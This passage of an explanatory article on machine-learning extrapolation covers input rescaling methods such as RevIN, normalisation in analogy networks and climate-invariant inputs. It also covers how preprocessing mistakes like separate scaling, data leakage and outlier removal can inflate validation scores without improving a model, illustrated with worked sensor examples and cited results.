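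No power works for f(x) = x + 5, because doubling x from 5 to 10 multiplies the answer by 1.5, while doubling it from 10 to 20 multiplies the answer by about 1.67. But this function satisfies a shift rule, f(x + t) = f(x) + t, so subtracting a measured level from the input and adding it back to the output would work.

The last task depends on absolute size, which the division removes. The network receives both triples as (1, 0.4, 0.6), so it must give them the same answer. Supplying the size as an extra input would restore the information, but a size of 30 is outside the training data, which brings back the original problem.

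In the sensor example, where y = 2x, the measured size can be the reading itself. Dividing the reading by its size then always gives the network an input of 1, so it learns only the constant 2. For a reading of 20, multiplying back gives 2 × 20 = 40, which is correct, but the extrapolation comes entirely from the assumption that the output scales with the input. If the true output levelled off at 25, the training data would be the same and the prediction would still be 40.

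Training data can show that a rule is wrong if it includes inputs of different sizes. Suppose the target is x² and the program uses k = 1. The network still receives only 1, but the rescaled targets run from 0 to 10, and squared error on those targets is lowest when the network outputs 5. The prediction at a reading of 10 is then 50 instead of the correct 100, which shows that k = 1 is wrong.

### Analogies with unseen sizes and positions

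The same idea can be applied inside a network. In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (2020), Webb, Dulberg and colleagues tested it on visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Each picture showed a green square whose brightness, size and position each had 42 possible levels. For example, if A, B and C have sizes 1, 3 and 4, D should have size 6. The network chose D from seven candidates.

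The training problems used only the lowest seven levels of each property, and five test regions covered successively higher levels. An encoder turned each picture into 256 numbers. The network then took each of these numbers across the four pictures in a candidate analogy, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. (It also applied a learned multiplier and shift.)

If we normalize the sizes 1, 3, 4 and 6 directly, we get −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Sizes 36, 38, 39 and 41 give the same four numbers, and so do 6, 18, 24 and 36. Normalizing removes the level and spread but keeps the relations between the objects, and the analogy depends only on those relations.

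The actual network normalised learned features rather than the sizes themselves, so success wasn't guaranteed. The encoder had trained only on small, dim squares in one corner, and its features had to keep changing in a regular way for larger and brighter ones. These are some of the accuracies from 2020, in per cent:

| How the features were normalised | Training region | Nearest test region | Farthest test region |
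|---|---|---|---|
| Over the objects in one problem | 99.1 | 77.0 | 61.6 |
| Over groups of four images from different problems | 83.4 | 56.1 | 46.3 |
| With fixed statistics from training | 99.9 | 33.5 | 6.3 |
| Not at all | 94.8 | 23.9 | 16.7 |

Averaged over the five test regions, normalising within a problem had a 42% lower error than the next best method. Batch normalisation with training statistics was almost perfectly accurate in the training region, but in the farthest test region it did worse than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven candidates. At test time it shifts and scales the features by fixed constants, so features from much larger squares still differ from those the rest of the network was trained on.

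Accuracy depended heavily on which images were normalised together. When Webb and colleagues used groups of five images, which mixed objects from neighbouring problems, accuracy fell to 31.6% in the farthest region. In another test, they multiplied the training levels by a factor of two to six. Normalising within a problem gave 77.8% accuracy at double the levels and 48.7% at six times, compared with 20.9% and 16.7% without normalisation.

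Another test used an older set of analogy problems in which the rule comes from one row of pictures and applies to another. Normalising each row separately gave 74.2% accuracy, while normalising the whole problem together gave 67.6%. In the test problems, only the second row had values absent from training, so combining the rows mixed familiar and unfamiliar values.

These results show that a network can recognise a correct relation between unfamiliar objects, but not that it can produce an unfamiliar value. The correct answer was always among the seven candidates, so the network only had to give it the highest score.

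A second task from the same work did require the network to generate images. The images showed a white square that moved and changed size, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicted the next image. The network trained on squares 3 to 13 pixels wide and was tested on squares of 13 to 31 pixels. It worked on normalised features, and the program reversed the normalisation before a decoder drew the image. The mean squared error was 0.0056, compared with 0.0507 for batch normalisation with training statistics and 0.0675 without normalisation.

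This is closer to producing absent values, but the decoder had probably drawn large squares before. Webb and colleagues point out that in the analogy tasks, no part of the system had trained on objects outside the training range, which implies that some part had in this task. The result is therefore evidence that the recurrent network can extrapolate, but not that the whole system can.

### Removing a level and restoring it in forecasts

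People use this kind of rescaling most in forecasting. A model receives a window of recent values and predicts the next ones, which may lie above anything in the training data if the series is growing. *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced RevIN, which subtracts the window's own mean μ from each value and divides by the window's own standard deviation σ. The model forecasts from the rescaled values, and RevIN then multiplies the forecast by σ and adds μ. RevIN also includes a learned multiplier and shift.

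For a window of 10, 12, 14 and 16, the mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 2.24. A model that has learned to continue straight lines returns 2.24 in the rescaled units, which converts back to 2.24 × 2.24 + 13 ≈ 18. The window 110, 112, 114 and 116 has the same rescaled values, so the same model predicts 118, even if its training targets never exceeded 20.

The rule behind this combines a scale and a shift:

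f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b, for a above zero

Here x is the whole window, and b is added to every value in it. The rule fails when the absolute level matters. Suppose a battery charges by ten percentage points an hour until it is full. The next value is 100% both after 60, 70, 80 and 90% and after 70, 80, 90 and 100%. RevIN rescales these two windows to the same inputs, so a model that gets the first one right must predict 110% for the second.

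*NoRIN* (2026) describes RevIN as nearly universal in modern forecasting models, but points out that shifting and scaling can't change the shape of a distribution. A window with many small values and a few huge ones is just as lopsided after RevIN. *NoRIN* replaces the linear rescaling with a curved, always increasing function, which can change the shape and still has an inverse.

*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models for Long-Term Time Series* (2026) changes how much of the level and spread the model removes. Setting a parameter called α to 1 gives ordinary RevIN, setting it to 0 gives no normalisation, and values in between leave part of the level and spread in the input. This could help with the battery, because a full battery would no longer look exactly like a nearly full one. But the part of the level that remains can fall outside the training range, so keeping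 more of it weakens the protection against unfamiliar levels.

A third method extends the idea to networks of sensors. In *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*, Hu, Gauthier and Naima (2026) use a reversible transformation that also accounts for which sensors are near each other. They tested it, RevIN and several other methods with the same forecasting network. The table gives the mean absolute error 12 steps ahead.

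| Data | Original network | With RevIN | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 126.81 | 127.88 | 124.96 |
| Traffic flow, San Diego | 48.70 | 58.07 | 46.26 |
| Traffic speed, Los Angeles | 4.09 | 4.54 | 4.04 |
| Traffic speed, San Francisco Bay Area | 2.27 | 2.60 | 2.26 |

RevIN increased the average error in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and forecast length. Hu and colleagues argue that normalising each sensor separately erases the difference between a busy junction and a suburban road. Traffic speed also resembles the battery, since cars already moving at full speed are unlikely to speed up much more. Hu and colleagues' own method did better, but only slightly in most cases.

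When the level was removed from the inputs but the output was not restored to its original scale, the error for wind power forecasts three steps ahead rose from 60.89 to 124.91. This was about twice the 62.52 of the original network, whose inputs were not rescaled.

These tests compare later data with earlier data from the same sensors, and don't report errors separately for values absent from training. Most traffic speeds in the test period had presumably occurred during training too. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that a mistaken scale rule can hurt ordinary forecasts, but they tell us little about how well a correct rule extends the output range.

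### When size should not affect the answer

If k = 0, the scale rule becomes f(sx) = f(x), so the program does not need to rescale the network's output. *Real-time smart self-mixing interferometry sensor with embedded neural network* (Novac, Rodriguez and Barland, 2026) tests a laser sensor with this property. Light reflected from a moving target re-enters the laser and produces a pattern of peaks in the laser's voltage. The shape and frequency of the peaks depend on how the target moves, but their height depends on how reflective the target is, so the network should ignore the height.

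Novac and colleagues compared two ways to do this. One network had an input layer that rescaled every segment of the signal to run from 0 to 1. The other lacked this layer but trained on segments multiplied by random factors from 1 to 100, so it had to learn from examples that height doesn't matter. Both networks trained only on repeating movements. They tested both networks on irregular movements, using signals with the same random factors.

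The network with the rescaling layer had a mean absolute error of 0.35 wavelengths per millisecond, compared with 0.43 for the other network. The mean squared errors were 0.22 and 0.40. With the rescaling layer, performance also stayed steady when the signal's size varied by a factor of 10,000. Random scaling worked best within the range of factors used in training, but its performance varied even there.

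A layer that removes the signal's scale makes the network's output exactly the same for every amplitude. Training on randomly rescaled signals only encourages this, and only over the range of scale factors used, so the network can still fail on factors outside that range.

Neither method extends the range of outputs. The training and test movements covered the same speeds, up to 2.5 wavelengths per millisecond, so only the test inputs were unfamiliar. The researchers say their sensor is valid only below that limit. The layer here also differs from layer normalisation inside the network because it removes a physically irrelevant quantity before any learned weights can act on it.

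### Using physics to choose the size

The right scale for dividing the inputs may come from a physical law rather than from their average. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) used this approach to predict how clouds and other processes heat and moisten the air. These processes are usually too small for climate models to simulate directly, because they fit inside a single grid cell.

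They changed three inputs. The first was the amount of water vapour in the air, which they divided by the maximum the air could hold at its temperature to get relative humidity. Suppose a kilogram of air can hold 10 grams of vapour in a cold climate and 17 in a warm one. In the warm climate, 13.6 grams of vapour would be outside the cold climate's range, but the relative humidity would be 80%, the same as for 8 grams in the cold climate.

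They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising air parcel, and divided the heat lost through evaporation by a measure of how dry the near-surface air is. According to the version published in 2024, *Climate-invariant machine learning*, they fixed these transformations in advance and ranked the alternatives on a moderately warmer climate. They then tested their choice further on the warmest climate.

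In the main experiment, networks trained on simulations of an ocean-covered planet with a surface 4°C colder than the reference climate. Tests used an ocean planet 8°C warmer than the training one, and a cold planet with continents. These are the mean squared errors from the 2021 version:

| Model | Cold ocean planet (validation) | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
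| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, transformed inputs, batch normalisation and dropout | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The two networks trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had almost the same validation error, but transforming the inputs cut the error in the warm climate by about 80%. A network trained directly on the warm climate had a validation error of 362, so the network with transformed inputs came fairly close without training on any warm examples.

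Beucler and colleagues left the outputs in their original units, so the network didn't have to reverse a transformation on them. They relied instead on the relation between the transformed inputs and the original outputs staying roughly the same as the climate warms. This holds only approximately because, for example, evaporation over land doesn't increase with temperature in the way the transformation implies.

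The transformed inputs did not always help. The transformation was designed for changes in temperature and doesn't necessarily handle a change in geography. When networks trained on the cold planet with continents were tested on the cold ocean planet, the error rose from 247 with raw inputs to 312 with transformed ones. Adding dropout and batch normalisation brought it down to 229.

The study also doesn't report how many of the correct outputs were absent from the training data. Errors in the warm climate are larger even for models trained on it, so heating and moistening probably reach higher values there. But the reported averages combine any outputs outside the training range with those inside it.

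### A sine wave and a polynomial

Changing the input can also make different regions look alike without measuring a size. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict sin x for x between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. One network received x, and an identical one received sin x and cos x.

| Network's input | Error in the training window | Error outside it |
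|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The errors are relative to the average absolute value of the correct answer. The pair (sin x, cos x) lies on a circle, and the training inputs cover the whole circle. Every test input is therefore close to training inputs, even though x itself is new.

That success depends on the target being a sine wave. Another function fits the training window almost as well:

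x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

The sine is 0 at both x = π and x = 3π, while this polynomial rises from about 0.007 to about 796. If the polynomial is the correct function, the network that receives sin x and cos x has an error of 99.8% outside the window, because its predictions stay small while the correct values grow very large.

With noise-free data, one could in principle tell the two functions apart. With noisy data it may be practically impossible. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on any test that uses only the training window. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between two functions there, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of examples. The test can't identify both functions correctly with a probability above

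Φ(√n·ε/(2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With 100 examples and a noise level of 0.1, the limit is about 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin. This is underspecification with a number attached, and the choice of input settles what the data can't.

In the sine example, the training data covered the full range of outputs, since the sine runs from −1 to 1 both inside and outside the window. A second experiment required outputs beyond the training range. Its target was x², with training inputs from 1 to 2 and test inputs from 2 to 10, so the correct outputs were at most 4 in training and up to 100 in testing.

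Here the useful change was to take logarithms of both the inputs and the outputs. The relation then becomes a straight line, log y = 2 log x. More generally, if a function of one positive input obeys the scale rule and has positive outputs, then

log f(sx) = log f(x) + k log s

so the power k is the slope of the line, and a model can learn it from the data instead of having someone supply it.

Taking logarithms of the inputs was the correct transformation, but it was not sufficient for the neural network. Outside the training range, a network had an error of 83.3% with the logarithms and 85.1% with the original inputs, while a straight-line regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. The logarithms of the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69, but those of the test inputs go up to 2.30, so the model still has to extrapolate. The regression can do that because it always continues in a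 straight line.

Choosing the wrong transformation gave even worse results. Taking the logarithm of the output but leaving the input unchanged made the regression fit exponential growth, and its error on the test range exceeded 9,999%. Its error within the training window was only 3.2%, compared with 1.0% for the correct transformation.

The contrast also appears in TabPFN, a network pretrained on tables of data that can make predictions without further training. Replacing x with sin x and cos x, which map unfamiliar inputs to familiar values, reduced its error on the sine wave from 226.2% to 0.1%. Logarithms only bring unfamiliar inputs closer to familiar ones. With them, TabPFN still had an error of 85.4% on x², because its predictions stayed near the range of the training outputs.

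### Binary digits and repeated patterns

Binary digits also let a network reuse what it learned elsewhere in the input range, provided the scaling constant puts the largest training input above 0.5. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* tests this condition on sine waves whose inputs run from 0 to 1. Extrapolation worked when the training inputs went up to 0.6 or 0.7, but failed when they stopped at 0.5 or lower.

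The failure at 0.5 comes from the first binary digit, the only one that changes when 0.5 is added to an input below 0.5. A network trained only on inputs whose first digit is 0 may ignore that digit and repeat its prediction from half the range earlier. The repeated prediction is correct if the wave completes an even number of cycles between 0 and 1, because the second half of the range then repeats the first, but otherwise it is out of phase with the true wave.

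Copying doesn't explain all the results. With about 22.6 cycles and training up to 0.7, binary-digit inputs gave an error of 0.018, where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean. Copying the wave would have given an error of 1.66, and sine and cosine inputs at fixed frequencies gave 0.97. The researchers say they don't know why binary digits worked so much better.

The method also fails in some cases that satisfy the condition. With 17 cycles, the error was 0.29 on the sine wave and 1.20 on a triangular wave. All the tests used artificial, perfectly repeating signals, so none involved tail values.

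### Predicting from the difference to a known example

The reference point can be a known example instead of a measured size. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) expresses a prediction as a function of other labelled examples. In the simplest version, the model receives one training example, called the anchor, and the difference between it and the new input.

A new sensor reading of 15 could have an anchor of 8 and a difference of 7. The training data includes readings of 8 and pairs of readings that differ by 7, such as 2 and 9. Only the combination of this anchor with this difference is new.

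The model turns the anchor a into one short list of numbers and the difference d into another. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. Two products are enough for y = 2x, and three are enough for y = x²:

2(a + d) = 2a × 1 + 1 × 2d

(a + d)² = a² × 1 + a × 2d + 1 × d²

With a = 8 and d = 7, the second formula gives 64 + 112 + 49 = 225, which is 15². A plain ReLU network that extended a straight line from a reading of 10 would predict about 200. Neither list has to extrapolate here, because each depends only on a number within the training range.

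The restriction to a few products makes this possible. In a table with a row for each anchor and a column for each difference, training fills in only the cells where the anchor and difference add up to at most 10. If the table is built from a few products, the filled cells can determine the empty ones. But if the sensor's output levels off at a reading of 12, the same few products no longer describe the whole table, and there is no way to tell this from the filled cells.

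The method also has a limited range. If anchors and differences both run from 0 to 10 in training, a single step can predict readings up to 20. A reading of 25 would need an anchor or a difference above 10, outside the training range.

Segal and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to predict extreme properties of materials and molecules. They trained their model on pairs in which the anchor had the lower property value, so it learned to predict higher values from known examples. For a new material, the algorithm searched for the anchor whose difference from that material most closely matched a difference between two training materials. They report that the method predicts well both inside and outside the training range. The other methods they tested also did well inside it.

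For materials, the difference is between two lists of chemical features, and its effect can depend on the anchor. For example, adding an element might strengthen one family of alloys and weaken another. The model needs enough products to represent such interactions, but each extra product makes it harder to determine the empty cells from the filled ones.

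## How preprocessing can raise a validation score and nothing else

RevIN measures the input's level and spread and uses them to convert the forecast back to the original scale. Another kind of preprocessing looks almost the same but takes the scale from the validation set's correct answers. A model can then get a perfect validation score on values absent from its training data without being able to predict any of them.

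Suppose the sensor's training data has readings x from 0 to 10 and targets y from 0 to 20, while the validation data has readings from 10 to 20 and targets from 20 to 40. A developer rescales each set by its own smallest and largest values. Readings become u and targets become v, and both run from 0 to 1:

training: u = x/10, v = y/20

validation: u = (x − 10)/10, v = (y − 20)/20

Because y = 2x, both sets reduce to the line v = u. A network that has learned this line from the training set makes no errors on the validation set, so its R² is 1.

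The score is the same if the validation data follow a completely different rule. For y = 7x + 100, the validation targets run from 170 to 240, and

v = (7x + 100 − 170)/70 = (x − 10)/10 = u

The same happens for every rising straight line. The table compares separate scaling with the ordinary method, which applies the training constants to both sets. The comparison assumes that the network continues its line beyond the training range.

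| Rule in the validation data | Validation targets | R², each set scaled separately | R², training constants for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | 20 to 40 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 7x + 100 | 170 to 240 | 1 | −74.5 |
| y = x² | 100 to 400 | 0.96 | −5.3 |
| y = 100 − 3x | 40 to 70 | −3 | −10.1 |

With separate scaling, the score therefore depends only on whether the relation rises and how nearly straight it is. It doesn't reflect the slope or the level, which are both needed to predict in the original units. No rescaled validation reading exceeds 1, so the network never has to predict beyond the range of its training data. As a result, the rule 2x and the rule that stays at 20 for every reading above 10 get the same score.

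### Converting the predictions back

For a reading of 15, the network outputs 0.5. The developer can convert this to the correct answer, 0.5 × (40 − 20) + 20 = 30, but only by using the smallest and largest validation targets, 20 and 40, which are labels that should not be needed for prediction. With those labels, the developer would hardly need the network, because the relationship is a rising straight line and the line from (10, 20) to (20, 40) gives every answer in between.

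Without those labels, the developer has only the training constants, which convert 0.5 to 0.5 × 20 = 10. Every prediction is then 20 too low, and R² falls from 1 to −11.

The conversion formula itself is harmless. *rfBLT* (2025), which presents a forecasting method, uses it on COVID-19 and stock-market data. The paper defines the formula with the smallest and largest values from the part of the series before the forecast, so both are known when the forecast is made. A forecast can exceed the past maximum, which gives it a rescaled value above 1.

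Separate scaling also fails in use when a single new reading arrives, because its smallest and largest values are the same and the formula becomes 0/0. With two different readings, the smaller always becomes 0 and the larger 1, whether they are 15 and 16 or 11 and 19. One remedy is to keep recent inputs in a buffer, as *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) did for an image classifier that adapts during use. With the last 32 images in the buffer, its two methods came within 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points of their error rates on whole batches of corrupted photographs. The buffer would still not give the sensor's developer the range of the targets.

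### Constants fitted on evaluation data

Separate scaling is an extreme form of leakage, in which information from the evaluation data reaches the model or its preprocessing. More commonly, a developer computes one set of constants from all the data and then splits it. For the sensor, the developer would divide every reading by 20 and every target by 40. The first layer can compensate for the change in the readings, so a network that would have levelled off at the top of its training range can still do so. The change in the targets may matter more. If the network ends in a sigmoid unit, dividing the targets by 40 instead of 20 lets it predict 30, but only because the developer took the divisor from the largest validation target.

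Preprocessing data before the split can bias the validation error in either direction, even when it uses no targets. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) showed this in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*; many statisticians had thought such preprocessing was safe. They define the bias as the average validation error minus the average error on new data, so a negative bias makes a model look better than it is.

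One of Moscovich and Rosset's examples groups rare categories. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, each with its own target value, and 20 training examples. Preprocessing labels a category "rare" if it has fewer than two examples, and the model predicts zero for rare categories. If the count also includes a single validation example, that example's category needs only one training example to reach two. The model then keeps the category and predicts the target exactly. A new example isn't counted, so its category needs two examples among those that were. If the target values average zero and have a variance of 1, their formulas give a mean squared error of 0.36 in validation and 0.72 on new data.

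Rescaling can also make a validation score worse. Moscovich and Rosset analysed the Lasso, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, after dividing each feature by its spread over all the data, including the validation examples. A validation example with an unusually large value for one feature increases that feature's spread. The rescaled feature then needs a larger coefficient, which the penalty shrinks more, and this shrinkage adds the most error on that same example. In their simulation with five features, leakage therefore made the validation error too high, but this didn't hold with 10,000 features. In another simulation, which selected features by their variance, the bias made a useful model look worse than always predicting zero.

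They also constructed a deliberately absurd transformation that leaves every input in the dataset unchanged and replaces any other input with one fixed value. A regression on noise-free data from y = x then has no validation error, but it gives the same prediction for every new input. Separate scaling fails in a similar way, because the validation score depends on scaling that can't be applied to new readings.

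The remedy is to fit every preprocessing step on the training set alone, as fixed rescaling does. In cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, the developer must refit the steps for each split. The score may well fall. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that test data scaled with past statistics may no longer match the training distribution, which makes performance worse. The same loss would occur when the model is in use.

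### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Moscovich and Rosset reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation and found that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validating, two of them by standardising features. The user guide for LIBSVM, a widely used machine-learning package, recommended scaling all the data before splitting it.

Counts of leakage in general are much larger. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects reviews from many fields, including a radiology review that found problems in all 62 papers it covered. According to Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and a later version listed 648 in 30 fields. These totals include many kinds of leakage, such as test examples duplicated in the training set, so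 they don't show how often scaling was the problem.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that scaling is usually among the least harmful kinds. Two studies measured it by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Roth compared leaky and clean versions of the same procedure on 2,047 tables of data. Fitting the scaling constants on all the data changed AUC by 0.000 on average, and by only about 0.005 when the tables were cut down to 50 rows. Picking the best of ten models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. (Roth's abstract puts every effect of preprocessing at 0.005 or less, but a chain of three leaky steps lowered AUC by 0.007.)

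Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found the same ordering on eight datasets. Fitting the scaler on all the data lowered AUC by 0.008 percentage points. Replacing each category with its average label, calculated with test labels included, raised AUC by 2.42 points, and copying a fifth of the test examples into the training data raised it by 1.52.

Leakage can affect particular cases even when its average effect is small. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) is a database of learning curves, which show how performance changes with the amount of training data. Leakage significantly changed at least one point on 12.3% to 15.4% of the curves with min–max scaling, 8.3% to 12.5% with standardisation, and 1.2% to 1.7% without scaling. Min–max scaling may be more sensitive to leakage because its constants depend on just two examples. These percentages count detectable differences, which can be tiny.

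A much larger effect appears in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026). Its example has four batches of 60 cases, with the share of positive cases rising from 25% in the first to 75% in the last. Accuracy is 88.3% with constants computed from all 240 cases and 82.5% with constants computed from the training cases alone. Baygin and colleagues present the numbers as a teaching device. Relying on the size of the 5.8-point difference would be unwise, because each training set already contains 216 of the 240 cases, so the two sets of constants should be similar.

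None of this evidence covers the separate-scaling example. Roth and Sharma split their data at random, so the training and test sets had nearly the same range. For 1,000 sensor readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, the largest is typically within about 0.01 of 10, and adding more readings from the same source barely changes the scaling constants. In a test on tail values, the largest reading rises from 10 to 20. Both studies also tested only classifiers, and Sharma's included no neural networks. Their results are a good reason not to worry much about scaling before a random split, but they are weak evidence about a test designed to contain absent values.

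Scaling can also leak information within a single training example. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) describes this in forecasting networks trained to predict later parts of a window from earlier ones. If RevIN uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole window, the earlier values carry information about the later ones. In the window 10, 12, 14 and 16, the first value becomes −1.34. Since the rescaled values must average zero, the network can infer that higher values will follow. In use, the later values don't exist yet, so the network loses this information. Constants computed only from the start of the window avoid the leak, but they fit badly if the level changes afterwards.

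### Smaller errors in larger units

An error can also shrink because the units changed. If a developer divides the sensor's targets by 20, an error of 2 becomes 0.1, and the squared error falls from 4 to 0.01, a factor of 400. Suppose one network has a mean squared error of 4 on the original targets and another has 0.02 on the rescaled ones. In the original units, the second network's mean squared error is 8, twice that of the first, even though its reported figure is 200 times smaller.

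R² avoids this problem if predictions and targets are in the same units, because the squared error and the variance shrink by the same factor. But R² can't be used to detect separate scaling, which also gave an R² of 1. Separate scaling puts even the training and validation errors in different units. A rescaled mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to 4 on the training targets, which span 20, but to 49 on the validation targets of y = 7x + 100, which span 70.

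Changing how scores are averaged can also raise a validation score without improving the model. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier is 90% accurate on a fold of 10 cases and 80% accurate on a fold of 90. Averaging the two folds gives 85%, but counting all 100 cases together gives 81%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who scores one model by counting all cases together and the next by averaging folds could mistake the difference for an improvement.

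### Percentage errors near zero

The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the size of the correct answer, so it changes when scaling moves the zero point. Suppose every prediction for the sensor's validation set is 1 too high. The percentage error is 5% at a target of 20 and 2.5% at a target of 40. Min–max scaling turns the error of 1 into 0.05 and the target of 20 into 0, which makes the percentage error at that target infinite. A target of 20.2 becomes 0.01, and its percentage error becomes 500%. Software may replace a zero in the denominator with a tiny number, but then one example can dominate the average.

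A user of skorch, a Python library for neural networks, described a similar problem in a GitHub discussion titled *Question: weird valid loss when re-scaling y*. After the user min–max scaled the targets, the training loss looked normal but the validation loss was far higher, and a percentage error from another library gave similar results. Targets near zero could explain this, but so could other faults. The user could no longer rely on the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

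Moving zero farther from the data lowers a model's percentage error without improving its forecasts. A temperature forecast that is off by 3 degrees at 10°C has an error of 30%. In kelvin, the correct temperature is about 283, so the same forecast has an error of 1.1%.

### Removing the values a model can't predict

Developers often remove outliers or clip extreme values before they evaluate a model. If these are the absent values, the score stops measuring whether the model can predict them. Suppose the sensor's validation set has 900 readings spread evenly from 0 to 10 and 100 spread evenly from 10 to 20. These are the R² scores of the two rules that fit the training data:

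| Treatment of validation targets above 20 | Rule that stays at 20 | Correct rule, 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0.81 | 1 |
| Remove them | 1 | 1 |
| Clip them to 20 | 1 | 0.66 |

Removing the high targets makes the rules look equally good, and clipping them makes the wrong rule look better. A filter can remove high targets even if it isn't defined by the training range. For example, a common filter drops targets more than three standard deviations from the training mean. For the sensor, that means targets above about 27.3, which would remove about 63 of the 100 tail examples.

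The same thing can happen with a missing category. A classifier that recognises every digit except 3 is 90% accurate on equal numbers of all ten digits. If a cleaning step removes the 3s from the validation set because the training set has none, the classifier's accuracy rises to 100%.

A developer has good reason to remove extreme values that are faults, such as readings from a disconnected sensor. But the value alone may not show whether a reading is a fault or a rare event, so the filter needs other evidence, such as a record of when the sensor was disconnected.

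### When a whole batch is available

Using test inputs in preprocessing is not always a mistake. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) distinguishes inductive learning, where a model must handle inputs that don't exist yet, from transductive learning, where it only has to label a fixed set already in hand. A library that wants to assign genres to its existing books has all their descriptions from the start, so preprocessing can use them without giving the model information it would lack in practice. The paper questions an earlier audit that found leakage in about 30% of 100,000 public programs, because the audit examined only the code, and code that leaks in one task can be legitimate in another.

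This defence covers the inputs but not the targets. Apicella and colleagues point out that the library model's inputs would still reveal the targets if they included shelf codes that staff had assigned by genre. In the sensor example, the developer can rescale the batch of readings between 10 and 20 using its own minimum and maximum, but must convert the predictions back using the training constants.

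Rescaling a batch by its own range works if the sensor has drifted and now adds 10 to every reading. The targets still run from 0 to 20, and the rescaling removes the drift exactly. If the measured quantity itself has increased, so that the targets run from 20 to 40, the same rescaling makes every prediction wrong by 20.

| What changed | Correct targets | R², readings scaled by batch | R², readings scaled by training constants |
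|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor drifted | 0 to 20 | 1 | −11 |
| The quantity increased | 20 to 40 | −11 | 1 |

The readings are identical in both rows, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which treatment is right. Scaling by batch also can't produce tail values here. It assumes that inputs unlike those in training still have outputs like the training outputs, and it helps when that is true.

A developer who uses a test batch should therefore state that assumption, the statistics taken from the batch, and the source of the constants that convert the predictions back. The batch's size and how it is assembled matter too, because a score from batches of 1,000 readings doesn't apply to a device that receives readings one at a time. Baygin and colleagues include two of these points in their reporting checklist, under which developers report the kind of new case the claim covers and the data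 used to fit each preprocessing step.

### Batches with a different mix of answers

Scaling by batch can fail even when all the inputs and correct outputs fall within the training range. Suppose a batch contains only readings from 5 to 10, with correct outputs from 10 to 20. Scaling by the batch's own range turns 5 into 0 and 10 into 1, and converting the network's outputs back with the training constants gives predictions from 0 to 20. A reading of 5 gets a prediction of 0 instead of 10. R² is −3, although the same network would make no errors if the inputs were scaled with the training constants.

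The batch's range was different because its answers were different, and the rescaling treated that difference as drift. A classifier can make the same mistake. Suppose a blood test averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, and half of the people in the training data are ill. A program subtracts the batch average from each result and classifies a person as ill if the difference is above zero. If half of the people in a batch are ill, as in the training data, the cutoff is 0.5 and the program misses about 5% of ill people.

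If 90% of the people in a batch are ill, the average rises to 0.9, and so does the cutoff. The program then misses about 37% of the ill people, while a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would still miss only 5%. If everyone in the batch is ill, the program labels half of them healthy. A validation set would not reveal this problem if exactly half the people in every batch were ill.

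## Tests that separate wider generalisation from a better score

A score can rank models wrongly even when the scaling is correct. Suppose three models predict the sensor's output at four readings where the true values are 25, 30, 35 and 40. All four are tail values, because the training targets stop at 20.

| Model | Predictions | Mean absolute error | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 12.5 | −5 | 0 |
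| B | 32.5, 32.5, 32.5, 32.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 19, 24, 29, 34 | 6 | −0.15 | 1 |

B has the smallest error and the highest R², but its prediction doesn't depend on the reading. Only C follows the relation.

The slope is that of a straight line fitted to a plot of the predictions against the correct answers. Perfect predictions lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. C's points lie on a parallel line 6 units lower, and A's and B's lie on flat lines.

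The mean squared error hides this difference because it adds two things together:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The sum is 156.25 + 31.25 for A, 0 + 31.25 for B and 36 + 0 for C. B's first term is zero only because its constant output, 32.5, is the mean of the four test answers. The training targets average 10, so B can't have learned 32.5 from them. A network that outputs zero for every input would become B if the developer standardised the targets and converted the outputs back using the test set's mean.

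### Slopes in noisy data

A high correlation does not by itself show that a network generalises to a wider range of outputs. Predictions of 20, 21, 22 and 23 correlate perfectly with correct answers spaced 5 apart, but their slope against those answers is only 0.2.

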